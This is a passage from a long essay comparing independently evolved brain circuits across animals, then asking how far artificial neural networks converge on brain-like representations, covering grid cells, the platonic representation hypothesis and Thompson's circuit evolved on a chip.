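It treats these features as convergent and hard to replace. Crows and monkeys also represent number in somewhat similar ways. Helen Ditz and Andreas Nieder found neurons in crows that respond most strongly to a particular number of dots and less and less to numbers further from it. The tuning is broader for larger numbers, as in the monkey prefrontal cortex.

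Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 examined how these brains develop and what cell types they contain. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared chicks, mice and geckos and found that corresponding parts of their sensory circuits form at different times and in different regions of the developing brain. This suggests that birds and mammals evolved the circuits separately. The finding is evidence against Harvey Karten's older proposal that birds and mammals inherited the same ancestral circuit, which is arranged in clusters in birds and in layers in the mammalian cortex.

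The other two papers found that some kinds of neuron had changed more than others. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues compared the genes active in individual cells and found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quiet other neurons, with mammals and reptiles. Excitatory neurons, which activate others, had diverged in much of the pallium. Two bird regions that begin in different places also became more alike in gene activity as they matured, so similar cells need not have similar origins. Nikolai Hecker and colleagues used neural networks to compare stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. These sequences were very similar in chickens and mammals for inhibitory neurons but varied for excitatory neurons. Neurons in one bird region most resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

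Birds and mammals both inherited a pallium, the same transmitters and many of the same cell types. They may also have inherited the pallium's main divisions. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* describes a model in which all adult vertebrates have the same four divisions, although biologists still disagree about how many there are and which ones correspond. The two lineages then expanded and connected this inherited tissue independently, so much of the likeness between their forebrains is parallelism. Their forebrains are more alike in what the circuits do than in where the cells are located.

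### Memory centers in octopuses and insects

Octopuses and insects are much more distantly related. Their last common ancestor, probably a small worm-like animal, lived more than 550 million years ago. Solé and Seoane count the octopus as another case of convergence because it performs many of the same tasks as other animals, despite having extra clusters of neurons that independently control each arm. Its memory center, the vertical lobe, allows a closer comparison.

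The corresponding structure in insects is the mushroom body. On each side of a fruit fly's brain, about 150 neurons carry information about smells to about 2,000 small cells called Kenyon cells, which connect to a few dozen output neurons. The signals fan out to many cells and then converge on a few. In the octopus, about 1.8 million fibers reach a lobe with about 25 million cells, which send signals to about 65,000 large output neurons.

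Fanning inputs out to many more cells helps keep memories separate. Suppose each smell activates 5 percent of the fly's 2,000 Kenyon cells, or 100 cells. Two unrelated smells would have only about 5 active cells in common (2,000 × 0.05 × 0.05). If the fly learns to avoid one smell by changing the connections of that smell's 100 cells, its response to the other hardly changes. Both animals have roughly 13 or 14 middle cells for each input, but this is probably a coincidence, since a honeybee has almost 200 Kenyon cells for each neuron that brings in smells, although some of those cells process vision instead.

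The circuits differ more in their detailed wiring. In 2023, Flavie Bidel, Yaron Meirovitch and colleagues used an electron microscope to reconstruct a small piece of the octopus lobe. Almost 90 percent of the lobe's cells were of a simple type that receives input from only one fiber, and each fiber feeds about 12 of them. A fly's Kenyon cell typically combines around seven inputs and responds when several are active together. The simple octopus cells can't detect such combinations, so any mixing of inputs must happen in the lobe's other cells or at the outputs.

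The site of learning also differs. When a fly learns about a smell, dopamine weakens connections between Kenyon cells and output neurons. In the octopus, the connections from the incoming fibers to the small cells change most readily, and they grow stronger. Tal Shomrat and colleagues found in 2011 that in the cuttlefish, a close relative of the octopus with nearly the same circuit, the lasting changes occur at the output end instead. The fan-out plan therefore doesn't determine where learning has to happen.

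Octopuses and insects both inherited neurons, synapses and common transmitters such as acetylcholine, glutamate and dopamine. Snails and clams, which are more closely related to octopuses than insects are, have no vertical lobe, so the lobe is probably new, though its plan may be older. In 2010 Raju Tomer, Detlev Arendt and colleagues found similar combinations of active genes in the developing mushroom bodies of a marine worm and in the vertebrate pallium, and proposed that both descend from one ancient structure. If they are right, the octopus's ancestors may have had that structure too, which would make the lobe's evolution less independent than the anatomy suggests.

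### The fly's compass and the rat's

In 1984 James Ranck reported neurons in rats that act like a compass. Each fires when the animal's head points in a particular direction, wherever the animal is, and the signal continues in the dark. In the mid-1990s several theorists worked out how a network might do this. In their models, each cell i has a preferred direction θᵢ, and the strength of the connection between two cells depends on the angle between their directions, for example as

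wᵢⱼ = J cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) − K,

where J and K are positive constants. With J = 1 and K = 0.2, cells with the same direction excite each other with a strength of 0.8, and cells with opposite directions inhibit each other with a strength of 1.2. The network settles into a single bump of activity around one direction. Because the rule is the same all the way around, the bump can rest anywhere, so its position can store the heading.

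The network also has to update the heading when the animal turns. In 1995, William Skaggs and colleagues suggested that two more sets of cells do this, one for left turns and one for right. Each set copies the bump and sends it back to the ring slightly shifted, so the bump moves around the ring as the animal turns. The theorists drew the cells in a ring for convenience, and a rat's compass cells show no such arrangement.

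Twenty years later Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found such a ring in the fruit fly. They held flies in place above a ball that served as a treadmill and imaged a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. A bump of activity moved around it as the fly turned and stayed in place when the fly stood still in the dark. In 2017 two groups identified cells that become active when the fly turns and send their signals back to the ring with an offset, much as Skaggs and colleagues had proposed. The complete wiring diagram of the region, published in 2021, confirmed the pattern.

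The fly and the models have similar architectures, but it is less clear how similar the fly's architecture is to the rat's. In 2019, Rishidev Chaudhuri and colleagues analyzed recordings of many compass cells in mice and found that the population's states formed a ring, even during sleep. The mouse's representation is therefore similar to the fly's, but researchers haven't fully worked out the mammalian wiring. The region most likely to generate the signal has few excitatory connections between its own cells, so the circuit probably relies on inhibition from a neighboring region. In young zebrafish, Luigi Petrucco and colleagues (2023) found a compass made of inhibitory neurons arranged in order of their preferred directions.

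Flies and vertebrates inherited neurons and excitatory and inhibitory synapses from a common ancestor. Nobody knows whether that ancestor could track its heading. Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth argued in 2013 that the fly's central complex, which contains the ring, shares an evolutionary origin with the vertebrate basal ganglia, a set of structures that help select actions. But the mammalian compass signal seems to arise elsewhere in the brain, so the fly and mammalian compasses may still have evolved independently.

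The theorists described wiring that nobody had seen, and it was later found in an insect. They don't count as a third independent search, because they were trying to explain recordings from rats and knew how neurons work. Their wiring may have matched the insect's because the task leaves few workable designs. A heading is a position on a circle, and the circuit has to hold it steady and shift it by the right amount. This supports Solé and Seoane's idea of a mathematical constraint more than Cannell's argument from energy, and it may not extend to tasks with a less definite structure.

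### Comb jellies and the origin of neurons

As far as anyone knows, the first four lineages compared here all inherited their neurons from a common ancestor. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* calls the neurons of jellyfish and those of animals like insects and vertebrates "almost certainly homologous". Comb jellies (ctenophores), transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs, may be the exception. Some biologists think they evolved neurons separately.

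In most animals, each neuron is a separate cell. Santiago Ramón y Cajal argued for this view in the 1880s against Camillo Golgi, who thought that neurons merge into a continuous network. Electron microscopes later proved Cajal right about the animals that had been examined closely. However, *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore* (Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues, 2023) reports that a one-day-old comb jelly had a network of the kind Golgi imagined. A single membrane enclosed all five neurons that the team reconstructed from the net beneath its skin, and there were no synapses between them.

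Burkhardt and colleagues did find synapses elsewhere in the animal, between sensory cells and the net and between the net and the cells that drive the swimming hairs. The statement in Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* that the comb jelly nervous system lacks synapses is therefore too broad. How signals travel within the net is still unclear. Its neurons have channels for producing electrical pulses, but they also contain many packets of neuropeptides, small signaling molecules that can spread through tissue and reach cells without a synapse. The reconstruction covers only an early life stage of one species, so adults and other comb jellies may differ.

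Fused neurons alone don't show that comb jellies evolved neurons independently. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* argues that they did, but suggests that the fusion came later, as a specialization. It bases its argument on other features: synapses with an unusual structure, a different set of genes active in the neurons, neuropeptides found in no other group, and the absence of several transmitters common in other animals. According to *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst*, early genetic studies failed to find the usual markers of neurons in comb jellies. Researchers could identify the neurons by their genes only after they switched to markers based on neuropeptides.

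The alternative is that all neurons have one origin and those of comb jellies later changed almost beyond recognition. The order in which animal groups branched off affects how plausible this is. Sponges and placozoans, which are tiny flat animals, have no neurons. If comb jellies branched off first, followed by sponges and then placozoans, a single origin of neurons would require later losses in both sponges and placozoans, while two origins would require no losses. If sponges branched off first instead, a single origin would require only the loss in placozoans. The second order makes a single origin more plausible, but neither order settles the question, because losing neurons may be much easier than evolving them.

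Biologists have argued since 2008 about which animal group branched off first. That year, Casey Dunn and colleagues compared 150 genes in 77 species and placed comb jellies first. The earliest branches probably separated within a few million years of each other, more than 600 million years ago, so little evidence of their order remains in the genes. In 2023, Darrin Schultz and colleagues instead compared how genes are arranged on chromosomes. Comb jellies and single-celled relatives of animals share some arrangements that sponges and other animals lack, which supports comb jellies as the first branch.

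Copley (2025), in *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*, disputes the statistics. Schultz's team estimated how often such arrangements would match by chance by shuffling each species' genes separately. Copley argues that this makes chance matches look too rare, because it treats related animals as independent when they share arrangements by descent. In his own analysis, several of the shared arrangements were no longer significant, but Schultz stands by the result.

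Support for placing sponges at the root of the animal tree has also weakened. In November 2025, Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King published an analysis in *Science* that placed them there. Dunn and colleagues found errors in it, and *Retraction of Research Article* (Thorp, 2026) attributes one of them to the unequal numbers of sponges and comb jellies in the data, which biased the scores. King and Steenwyk asked for the retraction themselves. According to *Scientific American*, Dunn believes the corrected data strongly support comb jellies. *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life* finds the debate no closer to an end than when it began.

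Comb jellies may also have evolved their own control center. An organ opposite the mouth senses gravity, pressure and light. A 2026 reconstruction revealed 17 cell types in it, 11 of them new to science, according to SciTechDaily's *This 550-Million-Year-Old Creature May Already Have Had a Brain*. Genes that help shape the bodies of other animals are active there in quite different patterns. Pawel Burkhardt, who led the work, concluded that centralized nervous systems seem to have evolved more than once. Jokura and Jékely describe the organ's own nerve net, made up of three fused neurons that coordinate the cells used for balance.

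Even if comb jellies evolved neurons separately, they started with existing parts, since single-celled relatives of animals already have electrically sensitive channels and machinery for releasing packets of chemicals. A second origin would suggest that evolution readily makes signaling cells and synapses from these parts, and would show that the cells can form a very different kind of network. Jokura and Jékely give another example in *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal whose inner net of 20 neurons has no ordinary synapses. Each neuron interlocks with its neighbors through small projections, which may pass electrical signals directly.

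### How owls and small mammals locate sounds

A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right, and both owls and mammals use the delay to locate it. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit in which each neuron in a row fires most when signals from both ears arrive together. The fibers from the two ears to each neuron differ in length, so they cancel one particular delay. The position of the most active neuron in the row gives the direction of the sound.

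Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found a circuit much like this in barn owls in 1990, and many researchers assumed that mammals had one too. But in 2001 David McAlpine and colleagues found that many neurons in guinea pigs responded best to delays longer than any the animal's head could produce. Antje Brand, Benedikt Grothe and colleagues found the same in gerbils a year later. They proposed that these animals compare the overall activity of two groups of neurons, one on each side of the brain, rather than identify the most active neuron.

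A simple model shows why a small animal might do this. Let a neuron's response to a delay t be

response = ½[1 + cos 2πf(t − t₀)],

where f is the frequency of the sound and t₀ is the delay the neuron prefers. A gerbil's head produces delays of up to about 130 microseconds in either direction. At 500 hertz, a neuron that prefers a delay of zero responds at 96 to 100 percent of its maximum wherever the sound comes from, and it responds equally to left and right. A neuron that prefers 250 microseconds responds at 96 percent to a sound from far on one side and 68 percent to one from far on the other. Its best delay never occurs, but its response says much more about direction. Owls use higher frequencies. At 5,000 hertz, a difference of just 50 microseconds from the preferred delay halves the response, so the peak itself is a precise guide.

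Harper and McAlpine calculated in 2004 which set of preferred delays would be most accurate for different animals. The best set was two separate groups for small heads and low frequencies, as in gerbils, and a spread of delays for larger heads or higher frequencies, as in owls. The same principle of efficiency can lead to different designs when bodies and signals differ.

Some researchers doubt that the mammalian code is so different. Recordings from cats in 1990 fitted Jeffress's model fairly well. Mitchell Day and Bertrand Delgutte found in 2013 that they could locate sounds more accurately from the detailed pattern of activity in a rabbit's neurons than from the totals on the two sides. Dan Goodman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with computer models the same year. These results don't prove that animals use the whole pattern, but they make it less certain that animals simply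 compare two totals. Researchers also disagree about how gerbils produce their long preferred delays. Brand and colleagues attributed them to precisely timed inhibition, but in later experiments on brain slices, inhibition hardly changed the timing.

Birds and mammals inherited the sensory cells of the inner ear, and a brainstem that processes their signals, from a common ancestor. Their eardrums evolved separately, more than 200 million years ago, so much of their ability to locate airborne sound probably did too. Both evolved neurons that detect when signals from the two ears arrive at the same time, but they probably differ in how the activity of those neurons represents a sound's direction.

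### Counting the independent searches

| Comparison | What both lineages inherited | What they searched for separately | Main difference in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and mammals | A pallium, transmitters, many cell types | A larger forebrain for complex tasks | Clusters or layers |
| Octopuses and insects | Neurons, transmitters, perhaps an early memory center | A large store for learned associations | Where learning happens, and how many inputs a cell combines |
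| Flies and mammals | Neurons, excitation and inhibition | A way to keep track of heading | Probably the wiring that sustains the signal |
| Comb jellies and other animals | Electrical channels, chemical release | Coordination of the body, perhaps neurons themselves | A fused net or separate cells |
| Barn owls and small mammals | Inner-ear cells, a hearing brainstem | A way to locate airborne sound | Probably the neural code |

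Each row contains at most two searches, but the table doesn't add up to ten independent ones, because mammals appear in three rows and birds in two, with much the same inherited equipment each time. Only one or two searches produced the neuron itself, depending on whether comb jellies evolved theirs independently. Every other search began with neurons, so the cases are evidence about ways of arranging them and provide very little evidence about whether another kind of unit would work as well.

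The reading most favorable to the reply is that evolution repeatedly produces the same functions and often the same broad plans, even when the anatomy differs. The octopus and the fly both spread signals over many cells before combining them, and the fly's compass matches a diagram made for rats. An engineer who knew one member of each pair could probably work out the main parts of the other. By that standard, even the comb jelly's nerve net is recognizable, since it has sensors, a conducting network and outputs that drive movement.

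A critic could argue that an animal's abilities don't determine how its brain is arranged, since birds can reason without a layered cortex, and cuttlefish and octopuses store memories at opposite ends of the same kind of circuit. This argument is strongest for detailed wiring and learning rules, where four of the five comparisons show clear or probable differences. The case that limits constrain design is stronger for broad plans, but a shared supply of neurons, synapses and transmitters would also make those plans the easiest to evolve.

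## Similarities between brains and artificial networks

Some artificial networks develop internal activity that resembles a brain's, even though they share no ancestor with animals. Most of the evidence for this resemblance concerns learned representation, one of the four levels of likeness, and relates only indirectly to architecture.

### Edge detectors

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that many neurons in the first visual area of a cat's cortex respond to bars or edges of light at a particular angle. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a program could arrive at similar detectors by looking for an economical description of nature photographs. The program treats each small patch of a photograph as a sum of features φᵢ, each multiplied by an amount aᵢ. It adjusts the features and the amounts to minimize an expression such as

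‖patch − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|.

The first term measures the error in rebuilding the patch. The second term grows with the amounts, so minimizing it favors describing each patch with only a few features. λ sets the weight of the second term. Olshausen and Field called the result a sparse code. After training, the features looked like short edges at various angles.

Sparse coding is the version of this result that best supports an argument from physical limits, because a brain uses energy for every spike and saves some by keeping few neurons active. But the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 was not penalized for activity, and many of the 96 filters in its first layer also became edge detectors as it learned to classify objects. Both programs learned from photographs, in which neighboring points usually have similar brightness except at the edges of objects.

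Neuroscience also influenced the engineers. According to Solé and Seoane, some image-processing filters were designed to imitate biological edge detection, and convolutional networks took their hierarchy of stages from earlier networks by Kunihiko Fukushima, who drew on Hubel and Wiesel's work. The sequence of stages was therefore partly copied from biology, while the edge detectors in the first stage are learned in training.

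### Predicting brain activity

Later stages of vision have no features as simple as edges, so researchers test whether a network can predict how neurons there respond. They record a neuron's responses to a set of images and run the same images through a trained network. Then they use some of the images to find the weighted sum of the network's activations that best reproduces the neuron's responses, and check how well it predicts the responses to the rest.

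In the best-known result, from 2014, convolutional networks trained to recognize objects predicted a substantial part of the activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the ventral stream (described in Dittrich and Kinne, 2025, *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*). Early stages of the networks best predicted activity in early visual areas, and late stages best predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex. Researchers later turned such tests into a benchmark, Brain-Score, and newer networks have continued to score higher on it.

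A weighted sum of several thousand network units can match many response patterns, including those of a neuron that works quite differently. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, cite findings that such fits can inflate similarity scores and that the choice of similarity measure can change which network looks most like the brain. A high score is good evidence that a network contains the information a neuron responds to, but weaker evidence that it computes that information as a brain does.

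### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that as networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, whatever their architecture, training goal or kind of data. It also argues that they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things.

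Huh and colleagues compared networks by checking which items each one represents similarly. Suppose two networks both process 1,024 items. For each item, the researchers would list the ten others that each network represents most similarly to it. If the two lists share three items, that item scores 0.3. The overall score is the average over all items, and two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

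Huh and colleagues applied this kind of measure to 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks agreed with one another more than the weaker ones did. They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two neighbors in ten matched. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

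"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests several reasons why networks might converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Training also favors simple solutions, and the paper predicts that this bias is stronger in larger networks.

They also derived convergence mathematically for an idealized world. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. In the best such network, the similarity of observations a and b is

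similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) P(b))] + a constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability of the two occurring as a close pair, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If two things occur together five times as often as chance predicts, the logarithm is about 1.6. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and that no two events share either. The probabilities are then the same for images as for captions, so a network trained on images and a network trained on captions end up with the same similarities. The formula contains nothing about architecture. Any network flexible enough to fit it will do.

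Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real images and captions don't match one to one. They also say that systems built for a narrow purpose, such as predicting protein structures, might not converge, and that some of the similarity among today's networks could come from researchers trying to imitate human thinking or from the hardware lottery.

### Stricter tests of convergence

Gröger and colleagues showed that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. One popular measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities in two networks. Its score for unrelated representations grows roughly with the width of the layers divided by the number of test items, a ratio that reached 8 in the comparisons of images and captions. Depth adds another bias, because researchers often report the best match among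 all pairs of layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600, so the deeper networks are more likely to match well by chance.

To correct for both biases, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and repeated the whole comparison many times. Let τ be the score that only about 5 percent of the shuffled comparisons exceed. A real score s then becomes

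corrected score = (s − τ) ÷ (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. With τ = 0.4, for example, a score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.17. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the ability of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, but for the nearest-neighbor score it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that capable networks increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances or the overall arrangement.

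Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even the agreement on neighbors between vision and language models is coarse. In a collection of about a thousand images, the nearest neighbor of a car may be the only other car. When the researchers searched among 15 million samples, the average overlap between the ten nearest neighbors in a vision model and in a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many candidates, the nearest neighbor in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same model of car. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, kept much more of their agreement. Vision and language models also kept their agreement when the researchers counted the nearest 1 percent of the collection as neighbors, but this tests little more than broad categories.

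Koepke and colleagues also extended the original comparison to 55 language models. Recent models that scored higher on reasoning tests were not more similar to vision models, contrary to the earlier trend, although the trend partly continued on two tests of ordinary language prediction. Longer captions increased the similarity, but only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap.

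Language models can also diverge from one another. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 of them on 800 reasoning problems. They split each model's layers at the point where a simple test could first predict whether its answer would be correct. The average CKA score was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, so the models seem to take in problems similarly but then process them differently. Untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so a high score need not reflect anything a network has learned. The scores are probably inflated, because the study used uncorrected CKA on layers much wider than the number of problems. But layers within a model usually have the same width, so width alone doesn't explain the drop.

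Researchers still disagree about how to interpret this evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but sees no consensus on what networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the similarity may be spurious correlation. The stricter tests suggest that networks form closely matching representations when they learn from the same kind of data, but only broadly similar ones when they learn from different kinds.

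### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells are the best-studied brain feature that researchers have said artificial networks rediscovered. In 2005, researchers reported neurons in the rat's entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, that each fire when the rat is at any of many places in a room, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Cells whose lattices share a spacing and orientation but differ in position form a module. A rodent has a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from each to the next. Grid cells probably serve path integration, the ability to track one's position from one's own movements. Damage to the grid system impairs this ability.

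A simple example shows how modules save neurons. A place cell typically fires at one position, so 12 place cells can mark 12 positions along a track. Suppose 12 cells instead form modules of 3, 4 and 5, and each module repeats its sequence of cells along the track. The combination of active cells repeats only after 60 steps (3 × 4 × 5), so the 12 cells can mark 60 positions. Updating the position remains easy, because a step forward always moves the activity in each module to the next cell.

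*Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) reported grid-like units in recurrent networks trained on path integration, though many of the grids were square. A DeepMind team reported hexagonal grids the same year. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues later used a theory of pattern formation to explain why path-integrating networks develop hexagons when their units can't have negative activity, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reported grid-like behavior even in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. But there were signs that the results were fragile. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) describes an attempt to repeat one experiment in which grids became much rarer once the batch size rose above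 the original 10.

The main challenge came in 2022 from Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track a position in a simulated room 2.2 meters square, varying the type of network, the training method and the form of the output. Most networks learned to track the position to within 10 centimeters. Few had even one grid-like unit, which was all Schaeffer and colleagues required to count a network as a possible success.

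Whether grids appeared depended mostly on the output the networks were trained to produce. Networks that had to give coordinates developed no grids, and neither did networks whose outputs imitated place cells with a simple bump of activity around one position. Grids appeared when each output combined a bump with a surrounding ring of inhibition, which real place cells lack. This combined shape favors patterns with one particular spacing, and when the units' activity can't go negative, these patterns tend to be hexagonal.

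Smaller choices mattered too. Earlier papers by Sorscher and others had described the ring as a difference of Gaussians, but their code used a different formula. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks with finely varied differences of Gaussians, only one exceeded the grid scores that the code's formula produced. Almost all networks with grids had a single module, and the width of the bump determined its spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the modelers had built the known answer into the task, and that such networks would probably not have predicted grid cells if nobody had known about them.

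Sorscher's group replied that hexagonal grids appear reliably under just the conditions its theory had specified. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that path-integrating networks almost never learn grids unless researchers insert them separately. According to the notes to their code, FieteLab's *Sorscher 2022 Reproduction*, Sorscher's group released its own code only after peer review of the 2022 critique, which had failed to reproduce key findings. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) also argued that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

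In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) see more agreement in the field than this exchange suggests. They don't consider sensitivity to settings fatal, because a brain could use the settings that work. They regard the unrealistic place cells as a more serious problem, but other models produce grids without them, including a later one by Schaeffer's group. The table shows what they say different requirements lead to in models that also keep activity low and nonnegative.

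| What the model must do | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Encode position efficiently | Place cells, or with extra assumptions, hexagonal grids with mismatched orientations |
| Encode position and update it from movement | One module of aligned grid cells |
| The same, with positions that only a nonlinear decoder can read | Several modules, as in rodents |

Economy therefore helps explain grid cells, but only together with a particular task. Reviewers for the journal eLife object that *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* doesn't clearly separate two uses of such models. A model can help biologists find the constraints that give grid cells their form if they already know what the cells do, or find what the cells do if they already know the constraints. Using a model to find both at once leaves more freedom to fit the expected result.

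An artificial network can also produce the same pattern as a brain through a different mechanism. Rodent grid cells seem to work like a two-dimensional version of the fly's compass. Dorrell and Whittington report that standard networks trained to path integrate, or track position from movement, instead split the problem into one-dimensional parts and track each with units that fire in stripes. These networks can path integrate without their grid units.

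Thousands of networks solved the task without grids, and this is the result hardest to reconcile with the reply's second premise, that limited resources leave few efficient designs. But those networks had to track only one small room, with little pressure to limit their units or activity. An animal that had to cover more ground with a limited number of neurons would have fewer options.

### Imitation and shared data

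Imitation could explain why convolutional networks resemble the visual cortex, since engineers copied its arrangement in successive stages. It doesn't explain which features those stages learn in training, or why vision models with varied architectures resemble one another. Researchers can also introduce imitation later, by adjusting a network until grid cells appear or choosing among networks by their Brain-Score. This selects for likeness to the brain, so the likeness they find isn't independent evidence.

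Shared training data explain more of the similarity. Koepke and colleagues would expect vision and language models to agree on broad categories just because their internet training data overlap. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study that identified overlap in datasets and tasks as a cause of convergence. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that training data strongly affect how well a network matches the brain. People also produce much of the data by choosing what to photograph, labeling the images and writing the captions.

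The structure of the world constrains what a successful system must learn about objects, since objects have edges no matter who designs the system, but it leaves open how the system is built. The constraint also depends on what the system can sense. Koepke and colleagues borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species has its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*, such as a tick's world of warmth or a bat's world of echoes. A machine trained mainly on signals that people can't sense might develop unfamiliar representations, even if it ran on ordinary chips.

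Lenient measures overstate the agreement but don't account for all of it. Agreement on neighbors remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction, and pairs of vision models still agreed when Koepke and colleagues searched millions of images.

If different architectures learn similar representations from the same data, we can infer little about a system's architecture from finding a familiar representation in it. An engineer who found edge detectors in a machine designed by an AI couldn't tell whether the machine used convolution, attention or something new. The edge detectors would still help people understand the machine, because knowing what a component encodes helps them work out what it is for. Evidence of similar representations therefore supports the reply's conclusion that future designs will be recognizable, at least for systems that learn from familiar data. But it doesn't support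 the premise that few architectures are efficient, and counts somewhat against it.

### Compression as a common cause

Dittrich and Kinne take the opposite view, arguing that evolution and backpropagation are so different that shared images and tasks can't fully explain why brains and networks end up alike. They think the common cause is pressure to compress. A system with limited memory and energy can't store everything it has experienced, so it needs a short description that still predicts what comes next.

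Dittrich and Kinne measure prediction by code length. If a system assigns probability p to what actually happens, recording the event takes −log₂ p bits. Suppose one system identifies cows by the grass behind them and another by their shape. The grass rule gives the correct animal a probability of 95 percent on familiar backgrounds, which takes 0.07 bits per picture, but only 5 percent on unfamiliar ones, which takes 4.3 bits. The shape rule gives 90 percent everywhere, which takes 0.15 bits. The grass rule needs fewer bits on average only when less than about 2 percent of the pictures have unfamiliar backgrounds. Dittrich and Kinne call the extra bits that such shortcuts require an "exception tax". They expect brains and machines that face varied conditions to end up with features that remain reliable when conditions change.

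This is a plausible explanation of why good representations resemble each other, and it connects the resemblance to limited resources more directly than an explanation based on shared data does. But Dittrich and Kinne underestimate the role of imitation when they treat the histories of brains and networks as almost completely separate.

Their proposed test also can't rule out shared data as the explanation for the likeness. They would keep the architecture and the basic data fixed, vary the range of conditions in a network's training, and check whether the network matches brains better when those conditions resemble an animal's experience. They assume that if shared data, tasks and architecture were enough to explain the likeness, only the network's accuracy under its usual conditions would matter. But changing the conditions also changes the training data, so someone who attributes the likeness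 to shared data would expect the same improvement. A better test would keep the data identical and vary only the limit on memory or energy. If tighter limits made networks more brain-like, that would be evidence for compression as a separate cause.

Even if compression is the common cause, it affects what a system learns, and systems with different architectures can learn the same short description. Dittrich and Kinne themselves expect brains to favor sparse signals and local learning rules, because energy and wiring are scarce, while machines with plenty of computing power can use dense networks with far more weights. They describe these as different points on the same frontier, so the design depends on the available resources.

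## Designs found by automated search

The reply's third premise rests on two searches, one by evolution and one by human engineers. Since the 1990s, people have also used computer programs to search for designs. These programs work under the same physics but have neither an animal's ancestry nor an engineer's training. Before such a search begins, people choose the search space, which is the set of designs the program can reach, and the score that determines which of them it keeps.

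### A circuit evolved on a chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had a program evolve a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a grid of logic cells, and software could change what each cell computed and which neighbors it took inputs from. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, which used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip. This corner was configured by 1,800 bits, so the search space contained 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², settings.

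The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson provided no clock, which would have made this easy. Each cell responds within 5 nanoseconds, while a cycle of even the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds. The circuit therefore had to measure intervals at least 20,000 times longer than the response time of its cells.

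The program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and gave the circuit a score proportional to

|k₁ ΣV₁ − k₂ ΣV₁₀|,

where ΣV₁ and ΣV₁₀ are the output voltages added up over the bursts of the two tones. The constants k₁ and k₂ ensure that a circuit that only copies its input scores zero. Circuits with higher scores had more offspring, whose bits differed in a few random places. By about generation 4,100 the output had no visible errors. Each test took five seconds, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

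Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some cells had no connection that could carry their signals to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit less reliable, and in one case it nearly stopped working. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. Chip designers normally try to keep such effects from influencing the result.

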